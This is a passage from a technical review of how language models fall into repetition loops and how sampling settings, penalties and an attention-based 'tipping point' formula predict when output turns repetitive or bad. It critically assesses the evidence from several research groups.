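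This evidence covers few repetitions, since a 23-token phrase fits into 320 tokens fewer than 14 times. Chen and Wang gave eleven newer models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences repeated up to 200 times and measured the probability of another repetition. The log-odds of continuing rose steeply at first and then, in most models, kept rising slowly, so barriers in newer models may never quite level off. However, the two findings could both be right, because Chen and Wang's curves describe the typical token, whereas a loop breaks at its weakest one.

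### How much the escape law predicts

At low temperatures, a plot of the logarithm of the escape probability against 1/*T* should be a straight line whose slope gives the barrier. In both models, Farid found a correlation of 0.997 between the barriers calculated from the slope and the measured barriers. The median difference was 6.9 per cent for 22 GPT-2 loops and 5.7 per cent for 21 Pythia loops, excluding loops that remained too easy to escape for a line to be fitted.

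The fit is weaker evidence than it appears because the escape probability and the barrier come from the same stored logits, and Farid acknowledges that the law follows almost directly from the softmax. The fit mainly confirms that the nearest exit dominates at low temperature. Farid also sampled 128 continuations for each of several loops and temperatures, and the share still looping stayed within 0.07 of the calculated value. This verifies the arithmetic, but close agreement was almost guaranteed.

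The softmax does not require gaps to widen or level off, so the barrier's growth is an empirical discovery about language models. The escape law takes this measured growth as an input rather than predicting it.

#### A barrier that does not match

A second formula gives the temperature at which half of all loops survive for *N* cycles. If the barrier has levelled off, half survive when $N m e^{-\Delta_\infty/T}$ equals ln 2, so

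$$T_{1/2}(N) \approx \frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}$$

For GPT-2, this temperature falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles, so 1/*T* rises by about 1.01. Under the formula, that rise should equal $\ln(1024)/\Delta_\infty$. Since ln 1024 is 6.93, the implied barrier is about 6.9, but the measured median is 4.2.

This agrees with the inflated barriers of 7.0 and 9.0 from Farid's own fits, which Farid attributes to competing exits. The fitted values of *m* correspond to about 40,000 equally good exits per cycle in GPT-2 and 6.6 million in Pythia. But Pythia's longest loop had 46 tokens and its vocabulary has about 50,000, so a cycle could have at most about 2.3 million exits. The constants therefore can't have their literal meaning, and the formula works here as a curve with two adjustable parameters.

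The results for long horizons are also extrapolations, because Farid assumed that the last recorded cycle would repeat unchanged after each run ended. This assumption makes the escape probability the same in every cycle. A decline close to 1/ln *N* then follows from algebra, so the data can't confirm it at 1,024 cycles. If barriers keep rising slowly, as Chen and Wang's curves suggest they might, long loops would be harder to leave than the formula implies.

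With the measured barrier and a single exit, the formula ranks the loops well but overestimates the half-survival temperature by a median of 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 39 per cent in Pythia. A version that lets the barrier rise and level off has a smaller median error, between 9 and 25 per cent for horizons of 4 to 256 cycles. It uses three numbers from each loop's greedy run and one constant per model. This version can usefully estimate how long a loop will last, but only after someone has run the loop and stored its logits.

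### Larger models and the range of usable temperatures

Farid repeated the measurements on four Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order.

| Parameters | Median final barrier | Temperature at which half of loops survive 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 |

The barrier determines how long a loop lasts. Larger models are harder to get out of a loop, but they seem to enter fewer loops in use. With the same prompts and sampler, Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6 per cent of texts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and in 4.5 per cent from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model.

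Raising the temperature removes loops but eventually produces nonsense. When Farid sampled 200-token texts at a temperature of 0.3, 68 per cent of GPT-2's and 74 per cent of Pythia-160M's ended in a loop. At 0.7, no more than 6 per cent did, and at 0.9 none did. To find the temperatures that avoid both failures, Farid counted a text as repetitive if it reused more four-token sequences than 95 per cent of human passages, and as incoherent if it was less probable under a separate small model than 90 per cent of human passages.

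By these measures, the share of coherent texts peaked at a temperature of 0.8, at 82 per cent for GPT-2 and 71 per cent for Pythia. At 0.6 and 0.9 it was below 25 per cent. The thresholds reject between 10 and 15 per cent of human passages, so GPT-2's peak is close to the best one could expect. For 2 of the 40 prompts in GPT-2 and 5 in Pythia, no temperature avoided both failures. The two larger Pythia models wrote mostly coherent text from 0.7 to 0.9, a wider range than the 160-million-parameter model did. These tests measure surprise and repetition, so a fluent text full of false statements would pass.

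The escape law also suggests the ratio of barrier to temperature at which repetition should break down, since this ratio determines how often a model leaves a loop. For the length of text in Farid's test, one escape becomes likely when the ratio falls to about 4.9. In 40 GPT-2 runs, a measure of how regularly the internal states recur dropped from 0.82 to 0.37 as the ratio fell from 12 to 5.6. This drop is roughly where the law predicts, but the runs used only five prompts.

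### Samplers that remove the exits

Farid sampled from the whole vocabulary, so every token that would end the loop had some chance of being chosen. Most deployed systems discard unlikely tokens first. A common method, top-*p* sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Chen and Wang call a position locked if the sampler discards every token that would end the loop, so that the loop is certain to continue. They prove that for thresholds above one half, a position is locked exactly when the loop token's probability alone reaches the threshold.

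Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token phrase and gives each token in it a probability of 0.95. If it samples from the full vocabulary, the chance of another complete repetition is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. Top-*p* sampling at 0.9 keeps only the repeated token at each step, so the chance is 100 per cent, and the loop can end only if the probabilities change.

A related method, min-*p*, keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a position locks when the loop token is more than ten times as likely as the next most likely token. Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a raw probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position under a top-*p* threshold of 0.9.

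Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated passages on each of their eleven models, mostly sentences from Wikipedia, with some dialogue, lists and code. With top-*p* at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages were still locked at the end, compared with none when the full vocabulary was used. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

Removing truncation is not enough to prevent endless loops. Chen and Wang asked for 360 pieces of structured output, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation. Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit in 53 of them, compared with 59 under its recommended sampler. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 40, compared with 54. Without truncation, every loop had some chance of ending, but over so few tokens a very small chance has almost the same effect as none.

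### Penalties that stop a loop and penalties that cannot

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which shrinks the gap between the loop token and a new word. Chen and Wang show that the penalty's success depends on whether it can keep growing. A fixed penalty of 2 only raises the probability needed for locking under top-*p* from 0.9 to 0.985, and the loop token's probability usually rises past that level as the loop reinforces itself. In ten of the eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 left at least 77 per cent of passages locked.

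A penalty that grows each time a word appears anywhere in the text left no passage stuck in a repetition loop, but it also penalises words that any text needs. With a mild version, Llama 3.1 8B produced 43 per cent of the requested items, down from 66 per cent.

DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is a popular alternative among people who run models on their own computers. Its penalty grows exponentially with the length of the stretch that the next token would repeat, so ordinary reuse of single words costs nothing. To protect formatting, it doesn't match across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. This exception limits the penalty. If the longest stretch between such characters has *g* tokens, then with the default settings and *g* of at least 3 the penalty on a loop token can't exceed

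$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,g-3}$$

The limit is 4.3 for *g* = 6, 7.5 for *g* = 7 and 13.1 for *g* = 8. Comparing these limits with the log-odds models reach after many repetitions, we should expect DRY to fail on loops of short lines and succeed on loops with longer unbroken stretches.

Chen and Wang inserted colons at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With the DRY sampler, 61 per cent of locked passages stayed locked when the colons were six tokens apart, but only 0.2 per cent did when they were eight apart. When six models wrote freely with DRY switched on, all 199 loops that appeared had no unbroken stretch longer than seven tokens. With the default samplers, this was true of only 48 per cent of loops.

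This is the most convincing prediction about repetition loops in the literature. The limit comes from the sampler's settings, the log-odds were measured separately, and the result differs greatly from what we would see if DRY stopped loops regardless of their format. However, it only predicts which kinds of loop will survive a particular sampler. The loops were also unevenly spread across tasks. In the runs on three of the six models, 62 of the 109 loops that survived DRY came from three prompts.

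Chen and Wang also used the analysis to design a penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs after the same 24 tokens, whatever characters lie in between. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, adding it to DRY cut the number of texts with loops from 167 to 34, and the number that looped to the length limit from 150 to 0. The new penalty alone left 92 texts with loops, one of which looped to the limit.

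For reasoning, it may still be better to use the new penalty without DRY, because DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Calculations often reuse expressions, and DRY penalises repeated sequences of three or more tokens. DRY also interferes when a user wants repetition. On tasks that asked for a text to be repeated word for word several times, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, with or without the new penalty.

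### Whether temperature causes a phase transition

Some physicists suspect that the change from repetition to nonsense is a phase transition, like a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. If so, a single number might separate the two failures for all of a model's output.

In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated at least 10,000 texts at each temperature with Pythia-160M. They replaced every word with its part of speech and measured how strongly positions far apart in a text were correlated. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero as distance increased. At 1.6, it faded quickly. Near 1, it fell roughly as distance to the power −0.2, a slow decline similar to that in human writing. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and small models of five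 other languages gave similar results.

They also found that repetition at low temperature is more varied than a single limit cycle. The number of distinct frequencies in the texts kept growing with text length, which suggests a very large number of loops with different periods. Both this variety and the transition emerged during training.

There are two reasons to doubt that this is a true critical point. Nakaishi and colleagues note that the model matches human text best near the critical temperature, but training fits the model to human text at a temperature of exactly 1, so the best match would be near 1 whether or not that temperature is critical. A strict phase transition is also impossible for a model that has a limited context window and samples from its full vocabulary. Every token always has some chance of appearing, so correlations must eventually fade exponentially at any temperature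 above zero. A phase transition can at most be a good approximation for texts that are short compared with the window.

Slowly fading correlations could also come from the hierarchical structure of a text. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) studies an artificial language in which a branching tree of topics and subtopics generates each 1,024-token text. Kühn and Rosenow calculated the exact probability of each next token, so training errors could not affect the result, and then varied the temperature. Correlations followed a power law at all the temperatures they tested, with no sign of a transition.

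This follows from the tree, where the nearest shared ancestor of two tokens lies one level higher each time the distance between them doubles. If every extra level cuts the correlation to a quarter, tokens a distance *d* apart have a correlation proportional to $d^{-2}$, which is a power law that arises without any special temperature. The artificial language also shows no repetitive phase at low temperature, so the loops in real models probably come from something the artificial language lacks, such as a learned tendency to copy earlier text.

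*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports two changes in one test, at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. It suggests the second is better described as a gradual crossover, because a model that draws words only by their overall frequency shows it too. The changes also depended strongly on the prompt, which agrees with Farid's finding that the usable range differs between prompts and is sometimes empty. Even if a model's output as a whole has a critical temperature, we can't use it to predict whether a particular prompt will lead to a loop.

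Nakaishi and colleagues suggest a more useful quantity, the length over which text stays natural at a given temperature. Away from the critical point this length is finite, and text that runs past it would become repetitive or incoherent. They think the length may be very large in modern models, which would explain why these models rarely repeat themselves at low temperatures. They haven't calculated it for any model.

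### Why reasoning models loop

Loops became less common as models and training data improved, but returned with models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times.

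All the models looped at low temperature, and smaller ones looped more. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, while the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate looped in 4 per cent. A perfect imitator would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

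They demonstrate one such error with a small transformer trained to find paths. Five branches lead outward from a central point, and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the path takes the correct branch with a probability of 0.7 and returns to the start with a probability of 0.3. The model can't learn which branch is correct, so it should divide the 0.7 equally and give each branch 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely single step, with a logit about 0.76 higher than that of any branch, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing a branch. With shorter branches, the model learned the correct one and the loops almost disappeared.

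This example explains how a loop can begin, which the escape law does not cover. The model falls back on an easy step, such as restating a fact, when it can't identify the hard step that would make progress. A higher temperature lets the model leave the loop but does not help it identify that hard step. When the training examples also included some wrong turns, the model needed an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

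Loops can also arise through a second mechanism, without a hard step. When several branches were equally good, the trained model gave some of them slightly higher probabilities, and these tended to be the same ones each time it returned. Greedy decoding therefore revisited the same wrong branches and reached the goal in only 44 per cent of cases, compared with about 99 per cent at every higher temperature tested. Training on paths biased towards unvisited branches removed all the greedy loops.

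Pipis and colleagues also reproduced self-reinforcement by replacing one in a thousand training examples with an endless loop. The model's early choices were nearly unchanged, but once it had repeated the loop several times, its probability of repeating it again rose towards 1. Rare repetitive texts in ordinary training data may therefore be enough to produce the growing barriers that Farid measured.

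The link to real reasoning models is looser. In one AIME problem, the small OpenThinker model got stuck restating how to form a two-letter word. Its teacher, given the same text up to the loop, made progress. That fits the first mechanism, but Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list all the steps a real model might take or measure the probability of each.

The escape law also doesn't cover some reasoning failures. Farid gave 18 grade-school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It solved 28 per cent of them at a temperature of 0.2, 61 per cent at 0.6 and 22 per cent at 1.0. It did best at the temperature the developer recommends, though with so few problems the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance. No answer contained an exact loop. At 0.2 the model kept checking the same step in slightly different words,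 and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. Without a fixed phrase there is no fixed set of exits, so there is no barrier to put into the formula.

### Predicting the start of a loop

No one can yet predict from a prompt and a model's weights whether a loop will begin. Farid adds that no one can yet use the same information to predict which temperatures will be usable for that prompt.

The difficulty of a task and the format of its output already give some warning of loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked AIME problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of attempts at the hardest problems and 13 per cent at the easiest. Under the default samplers, Chen and Wang found loops in 21 per cent of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs and none of its prose. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found loops in 16 per cent of structured outputs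 and 7 per cent of prose. Neither predictor uses any dynamics, and a dynamical theory of when loops begin would have to do better than both.

Detecting a loop early is easier than predicting it from the prompt. Farid's review cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) on signs of a loop that appear in the residual stream before the loop is visible in the text. Chen and Wang cite Duan and colleagues (2026), who flag reasoning loops early. Both methods work only after the model has started generating text.

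### Attempts to control loops with temperature

Farid used the escape analysis to design three controllers for GPT-2. The first raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop, just enough to make escape likely. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in a loop from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The second deleted the loop back to its first token and sampled again from there. At a base temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature continuously in response to repetition and surprise. Between 21 and 83 per cent of its texts were coherent, depending on the settings, so even the best setting was effectively no better than a fixed temperature of 0.8, which produced 82 per cent.

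Farid's explanation is that the text itself keeps the model in the loop, while all three controllers mainly change the randomness of sampling. The escape law contains two quantities, the gap and the temperature, and Chen and Wang's more successful penalties act on the gap. However, in Farid's tests, a standard repetition penalty that removed GPT-2's loops also made 73 per cent of its texts incoherent. Farid proposes editing the model's stored context or steering its residual stream instead, but has not yet tested either.

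## A formula for when an answer turns from good to bad

The escape law for repetition loops applies only after a loop has begun. Frank Yingjie Huo and Neil Johnson, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula that would give a warning before the model writes anything. The formula uses the prompt and the model's learned vectors to calculate $n^*$, the number of good outputs before the first bad one. They count text as bad if it is false, harmful, misleading, irrelevant or repetitive.

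The algebra is sound for a single attention head, apart from one gap at the first generated token. It is much less certain that the formula predicts what complete language models do. Its main tests reuse three prompts, and most of the answers in those tests were bad from the start.

### Tokens as spins

Physicists often model a magnet as a collection of spins, small arrows whose energy depends on how well they line up. Huo and Johnson (2025), in *Capturing AI's Attention*, describe a single attention head in the same way. Each token's vector is a spin, and a pair of tokens has the energy

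$$H(S_j,S_i) = -\,S_j W S_i^{\top}$$

where *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. Tokens that match well have low energy. In a physical system at a fixed temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises, and the softmax applies the same exponential to attention scores. The spin model is therefore an exact translation of ordinary attention into the vocabulary of physics. By itself it predicts nothing that the usual equations don't.

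The head averages the token vectors using these weights. Call the result the context vector, *c*. In this simplified model, the next token under greedy decoding is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with *c*. If *B* is the vector for a good continuation and *D* the vector for a bad one, the head writes the bad one when

$$c\cdot(D-B) > 0$$

Huo and Johnson illustrated this with a vocabulary of four words, THEY, ARE, GOOD and EVIL, each represented by a three-dimensional vector. After the prompt "THEY ARE", a flat boundary divides the space. The head outputs GOOD if the vector for EVIL lies on one side of the boundary, and EVIL if it lies on the other. When they added information about word order, the boundary turned a little with each new token. In one simulation, it passed the vector for EVIL partway through, and the output changed from GOOD to EVIL. They had no formula for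 when this would happen.

Three weeks later, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived a formula by solving for the step at which the two dot products become equal. In their example the formula gave $n^* = 10$, and so did a simulation of the head. The simulation evaluates the same equations, so the agreement checks the algebra but is not evidence about trained models, which they did not test.

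### Deriving the tipping point

Suppose the prompt is a single neutral token *A*, and the head has already written *n* copies of *B*. To keep the algebra short, let the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity. The newest token is a *B*, so it sets the attention weights. The prompt token receives a weight proportional to $e^{A\cdot B}$, and each copy of *B* receives a weight proportional to $e^{B\cdot B}$. Up to a positive factor, the context vector is

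$$c \propto e^{A\cdot B}A + n\,e^{B\cdot B}B$$

Taking the dot product with *D* − *B* gives the lead of the bad continuation over the good one:

$$c\cdot(D-B) \propto n\,e^{B\cdot B}(B\cdot D - B\cdot B) - e^{A\cdot B}(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)$$

The second term measures how strongly the prompt favours the good continuation, and it stays constant throughout the answer. The first term changes by the same amount with each good token. If that amount is positive, the combined effect of the good tokens eventually outweighs the effect of the prompt, and the output switches to *D*.

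Setting the expression to zero and solving for *n* gives the tipping point. A prompt with several tokens $P_i$ contributes one term for each:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The result is rounded up to a whole number. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gave the formula without the effective temperature $T_{\text{eff}}$. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added it to represent the division by $\sqrt{d}$ inside attention. GPT-2's attention heads have $d = 64$ dimensions, so $T_{\text{eff}}$ would be 8. It is separate from the sampling temperature, which the derivation assumes is close to zero.

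For a simple prompt *A*, two comparisons decide which of three things happens:

- If *A* matches *D* better than *B*, the first output is already bad and $n^*$ is 0.
- If *A* matches *B* better, but *B* matches *D* better than it matches itself, the answer starts well and tips after $n^*$ good outputs.
- If *A* matches *B* better, and *B* matches itself at least as well as it matches *D*, the answer never tips.

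A vector can match another vector better than it matches itself because the dot product depends on length as well as direction. The dot product $B\cdot B$ is the squared length of *B*, so $B\cdot D$ can exceed it only if *D* is longer than *B* and points in a roughly similar direction. A good answer can therefore tip later on only if the vectors differ in length. This cannot happen in the particle model of clustering, where all the vectors have the same length.

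A longer *D* also prevents the one-head model from returning to good output after it tips to bad. Once the head has written one *D*, that token and every *B* before it match *D* better than they match *B*.

### A worked example

Johnson and Huo use the two-dimensional vectors *A* = (0.4, −0.3), *B* = (0.8, 0) and *D* = (0.9, 0.5), and the results below take the effective temperature as 1. The four dot products we need are $A\cdot B = 0.32$, $A\cdot D = 0.21$, $B\cdot B = 0.64$ and $B\cdot D = 0.72$. Each *A* in the prompt therefore favours the good continuation by 0.11, and each *B* in the answer favours the bad one by 0.08. For the context AA,

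$$n^* = \frac{2\times 0.11\times e^{0.32}}{0.08\times e^{0.64}} \approx 2.00$$

The head writes *B* twice and then *D*.

A third kind of content, *C*, can move the tipping point in either direction. In the table, two copies of *C* are added between the two *A*s.

| Context | Effect of each *C* | $n^*$ before rounding | $n^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | none | 2.00 | 2 |
| ACCA with *C* = (0.2, 0.2) | favours *D* by 0.12 | 0.14 | 1 |
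| ACCA with *C* = (−0.2, −0.2) | favours *B* by 0.12 | 3.34 | 4 |

In the first row, the prompt's two *A*s together receive 59 per cent of the attention after one *B* and 42.07 per cent after two. The output turns from good to bad when their share drops below 42.11 per cent. Johnson and Huo describe this as attention spreading so thin that it "suddenly snaps". The same dispersion causes trouble on long inputs, but here the model's own output draws attention away from the prompt.

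#### What the formula implies for prompts

The formula implies that good content in the prompt brings the tipping point closer. A *B* in the prompt counts exactly like a *B* in the answer, so each one reduces $n^*$ by one. Each *D* in the prompt reduces $n^*$ by more, about 4.6 in the worked example. Content delays tipping if it matches *B* better than it matches *D*, which *B* itself does not do in the delayed regime. This prediction would make a distinctive test, because most people would expect examples of good answers to delay tipping.

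Words at right angles to both *B* and *D* have no effect. In Johnson and Huo's example, the tipping point is 3 for the prompt A and 6 for ACCA. The two *C*s are at right angles to everything else, so the increase comes entirely from the second *A*.

By the same reasoning, Johnson and Huo argue that saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot makes no difference to whether its answer turns bad. They assume that the vectors for polite words are nearly at right angles to those for the substance of an answer. This assumption is doubtful for GPT-2, because Farid found that its token vectors mostly point in similar directions. A polite word could then slightly favour *B* or *D*, and the formula doesn't determine which.

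The formula does not depend on the order of the prompt either, but the head's output does. When the head produces its first token, the last token of the prompt sets the attention weights, whereas the formula assumes that a *B* sets them. With *C* = (0.2, 0.2), the formula gives a tipping point of 1 for both ACCA and AACC. The head's own equations give the same result for ACCA, but for AACC the first output is already *D*. The formula is therefore exact only after the first good output, and the first token has to be checked separately.

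Order also matters in trained models. Johnson and Huo show conversations in which GPT-2's answer to a question about vaccines, self-harm or hurting people changes from good to bad depending on which questions about the Earth's shape came earlier and in what order.

### Adding layers

At first, Johnson and Huo argued that the dozens of layers in a real model would make tipping more likely. In a 10-layer simulation, they found that the vectors for *A*, *B* and *D* moved closer together while *C* moved away. They inferred that a deep network can bring bad content close to good content even if the two start far apart. They expected the effect to be strongest in the largest commercial models, which they assumed had the most layers. But larger models aren't always deeper, as the *K2-Horizon* family shows.

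*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that, in open models, the gaps between competing dot products grew by a factor of up to 617 from the first layer to the second-to-last. Longer vectors alone could produce that much growth, because a dot product increases with the length of both vectors. If every vector became 25 times longer and no angle changed, the gaps would grow by a factor of 625. Residual streams usually lengthen as layers add to them, so the figure alone can't show that the layers push good and bad content into a special arrangement.

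#### The finite-depth theory

In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) replace the single head with a stack of layers. As in the analysis of rank collapse, the output is a sum over paths that either go through attention or skip it at each layer. Huo and Johnson write this sum as a product of matrices, one per layer.

The theory becomes simple if each layer has one head and identity matrices, and if we leave out MLPs, normalisation and word order. Every token's final vector is then a mixture of the prompt *A* and the good output *B*. Let *m* be the share that comes from the prompt. The output tips when *m* falls to

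$$m^* = \frac{B\cdot D - B\cdot B}{(A\cdot B - A\cdot D) + (B\cdot D - B\cdot B)}$$

For the vectors in the worked example, the threshold is 0.08/0.19, or 42.11 per cent, the same as for one head. Adding layers changes how quickly the prompt's share falls as the answer grows, but not the threshold.

In this model, each layer passes more of the prompt to later positions, so a deeper network's answer turns from good to bad later. The delay soon levels off because the vectors grow with depth, which makes attention more selective, until each token attends almost only to itself and further layers add nothing. About five layers were enough to reproduce the result for networks of up to 20 layers. If the vectors are rescaled at every layer, attention stays spread out and the delay keeps growing with depth.

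This seems to conflict with the earlier expectation that more layers make tipping more likely. Both could be true, since one argument concerns where the vectors end up and the other concerns timing, but together they don't clearly predict what will happen in a model of a given depth.

Huo and Johnson also derive a version for many heads with learned matrices, which is exact for attention without MLPs or normalisation. Because it uses the attention weights from a completed pass through the network, it can reconstruct how information moved during that pass, but forecasting a later token would require attention weights for text the model has not yet written.

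They argue that MLPs and normalisation change when tipping happens but don't remove its cause. As evidence, they show that GPT-2 falls into repeated output when complete, without its MLPs, and with attention alone, so attention can evidently produce repetition by itself. But removing the MLPs from a trained model damages it badly, so the repetition in the reduced models may have a different cause from bad answers in the complete model.

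### Tests on trained models

To apply the formula to a real model, Johnson and Huo replaced single tokens with groups of phrases. For a question about the shape of the Earth, *B* stands for answers meaning "round" and *D* for answers meaning "flat". They wrote six phrases for each, ran them through the model and averaged the vectors from its second-to-last layer. They call the two groups basins, using the word more loosely than in "basin of attraction".

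The text so far is also represented by an average of its token vectors, *C*. (This *C* is the whole context, unlike the extra content in the worked example.) The forecast depends mainly on what physicists would call an order parameter, a single number whose sign separates the two kinds of output:

$$x = C\cdot(D-B)$$

A positive *x* favours bad output and a negative *x* favours good output.

The first systematic test used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from OpenAI, EleutherAI and Meta. Each model received prompts about a flat Earth, vaccines and hurting people, along with a factual control about a capital city. Excluding the control, the formula correctly identified whether tipping was immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always answering "immediate" would have been correct in 13.

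The score was 15 of 16, or 94 per cent, with two cases close to the boundary excluded. Johnson and Huo give the same percentage and say that the formula has no free parameters. Huo and Johnson then added the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and reported 19 correct cases out of 21. This test uses only the sign of *x* to separate immediate from delayed tipping, so it doesn't test the finite-depth theory's account of how layers change the timing.

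#### How much the scores show

Johnson and Huo report a probability of 0.0003 that coin tosses would do as well as the result of 15 out of 16. But 13 of the 18 answers tipped immediately, so a fairer comparison is guessing that is right 72 per cent of the time. Such guessing would get at least 16 out of 18 right about 9 per cent of the time. If the same rate applied to the later test, it would get at least 19 out of 21 right about 4 per cent of the time.

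Even these figures depend on treating the cases as independent, but every model received the same three prompts and the same basin phrases. For two of the prompts, alignment with *D* over *B* had the same sign in all six models. Johnson and Huo treat this consistency as their main statistical evidence. It suggests that the result isn't a quirk of one model, but it could equally come from something the models share, such as the wording of the phrases. It is also little evidence of how the formula would do on a fourth prompt. Huo and Johnson acknowledge the dependence between cases, and the uneven split between immediate and delayed tipping, in the supplement to their July paper.

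The most original part of the theory has the least evidence. In the first test, 13 of the 18 answers tipped immediately, so at most five could show whether the formula gets a delay right. The score also depends only on the class of timing, and Johnson and Huo regard an error of one output either way as within the expected accuracy. Predicting $n^*$ exactly would be difficult, because it depends exponentially on the dot products. If these were around 1,000, raising $A\cdot B$ by 1 per cent at an effective temperature of 8 would multiply the prompt's exponential factor by about 3.5.

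#### Reading the first token

The forecast depends partly on the answer's first token. Johnson and Huo let the model generate this token, add it to the prompt and recalculate the prompt's vector. If the new vector matches *D* at least as well as it matches *B*, they predict immediate tipping. Otherwise they use the formula.

This is a reasonable way to deal with the formula's gap at the first token, but it weakens the test. On the token-level measure, an answer has tipped at the first step where the vector for the text so far matches *D* at least as well as it matches *B*. At the first generated token, the prediction uses the same comparison on the same vector, so a forecast of immediate tipping is almost bound to agree with the observation. The 19 of 21 figure also relies on this measure.

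As a more independent check in the first test, Johnson and Huo generated 300 tokens for each of the 24 combinations, including the controls, and split the text into 704 sentences. Claude, Anthropic's language model, labelled each sentence as good or bad from its meaning, and human labels matched every time. In 16 of the 18 cases, the sentence labels and the vector measure agreed on whether bad output appeared. This result is separate from the formula's score, which was also 16.

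The check would be more convincing if "bad" had a narrower meaning. It covered off-topic and degenerate sentences as well as false or harmful ones. Small models often produce off-topic or degenerate text under greedy decoding, as GPT-2's repetition loops showed. Always predicting a bad sentence within 300 tokens might work about as well as the formula.

#### Negation and the choice of phrases

Both disagreements involved negation. The vector for a sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" lies close to the vectors for flat-Earth claims, although its meaning is the opposite. Johnson and Huo present this as the precise boundary of their approximation. This is awkward for a theory of harmful answers, because safe advice is often negative and can differ from dangerous advice by a single word, as in "Do not take these two medicines together."

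The forecast also depends on which phrases define good and bad. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases in each group 200 times, many of the 95 per cent intervals included zero, so it was often unclear which way the prompt leaned. They say that six phrases give such a calculation little statistical power, that the basins stayed stable with larger sets, and that a separately written program using different phrases reproduced the main comparison.

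Vector length could also skew the order parameter, which uses raw dot products. If the average vector for the bad phrases is longer than the one for the good phrases, *x* can be positive for almost any prompt whose vector points roughly the same way as both. Phrase length could cause such a difference. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 gives the first token of a text a very long vector. If the tested models do the same, that vector could dominate the average for a short phrase. A five-word phrase would then have a longer average vector than a six-word phrase, whatever the two phrases mean.

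Johnson and Huo report cosine differences, which remove the effect of length, but only as a diagnostic for cases near the boundary. Repeating the test with phrases of equal length, or without each phrase's first token, would show whether the effect of length matters.

The formula has "no free parameters" in the sense that no number was fitted to each model, but the phrases, the layer and the method of averaging still had to be chosen. The choice of layer matters a great deal, because vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. Johnson and Huo take this as a sign that the formula depends on meaning the model has learned. They chose the second-to-last layer because the formula stands in for the last one. That is a principled reason, but the choice would still have to be confirmed by a test on new prompts.

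Johnson and Huo present their picture as a simplification, comparing it to a paper plane, which cannot capture the details of modern aviation. Huo and Johnson say the mechanism doesn't cover every failure of a language model. Their other evidence, from chatbot audits and logs of real conversations, concerns exchanges of many turns rather than single answers.

A stronger test of the formula would use several hundred new questions, fix the phrases beforehand and make every forecast from the prompt alone. People who could not see the forecasts would then mark the first false statement in each answer. The test would also compare the formula with the share of bad answers on similar questions, and with a simple classifier trained on the same vectors. If the formula also distinguished answers that fail after two sentences from answers that fail after ten, that would be strong evidence for the mechanism.

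### Depth, temperature and attention entropy

Three further experiments concern parts of the theory but do not test when an answer becomes false. In the first, Huo and Johnson followed the order parameter through all 36 layers of Pythia-12B, using a flat-Earth example made of 5 context tokens, 31 good tokens and 29 bad tokens. They report that the layers built up the separation between good and bad content, which was not ready-made in the input vectors, and then amplified it more strongly than in the factual control.

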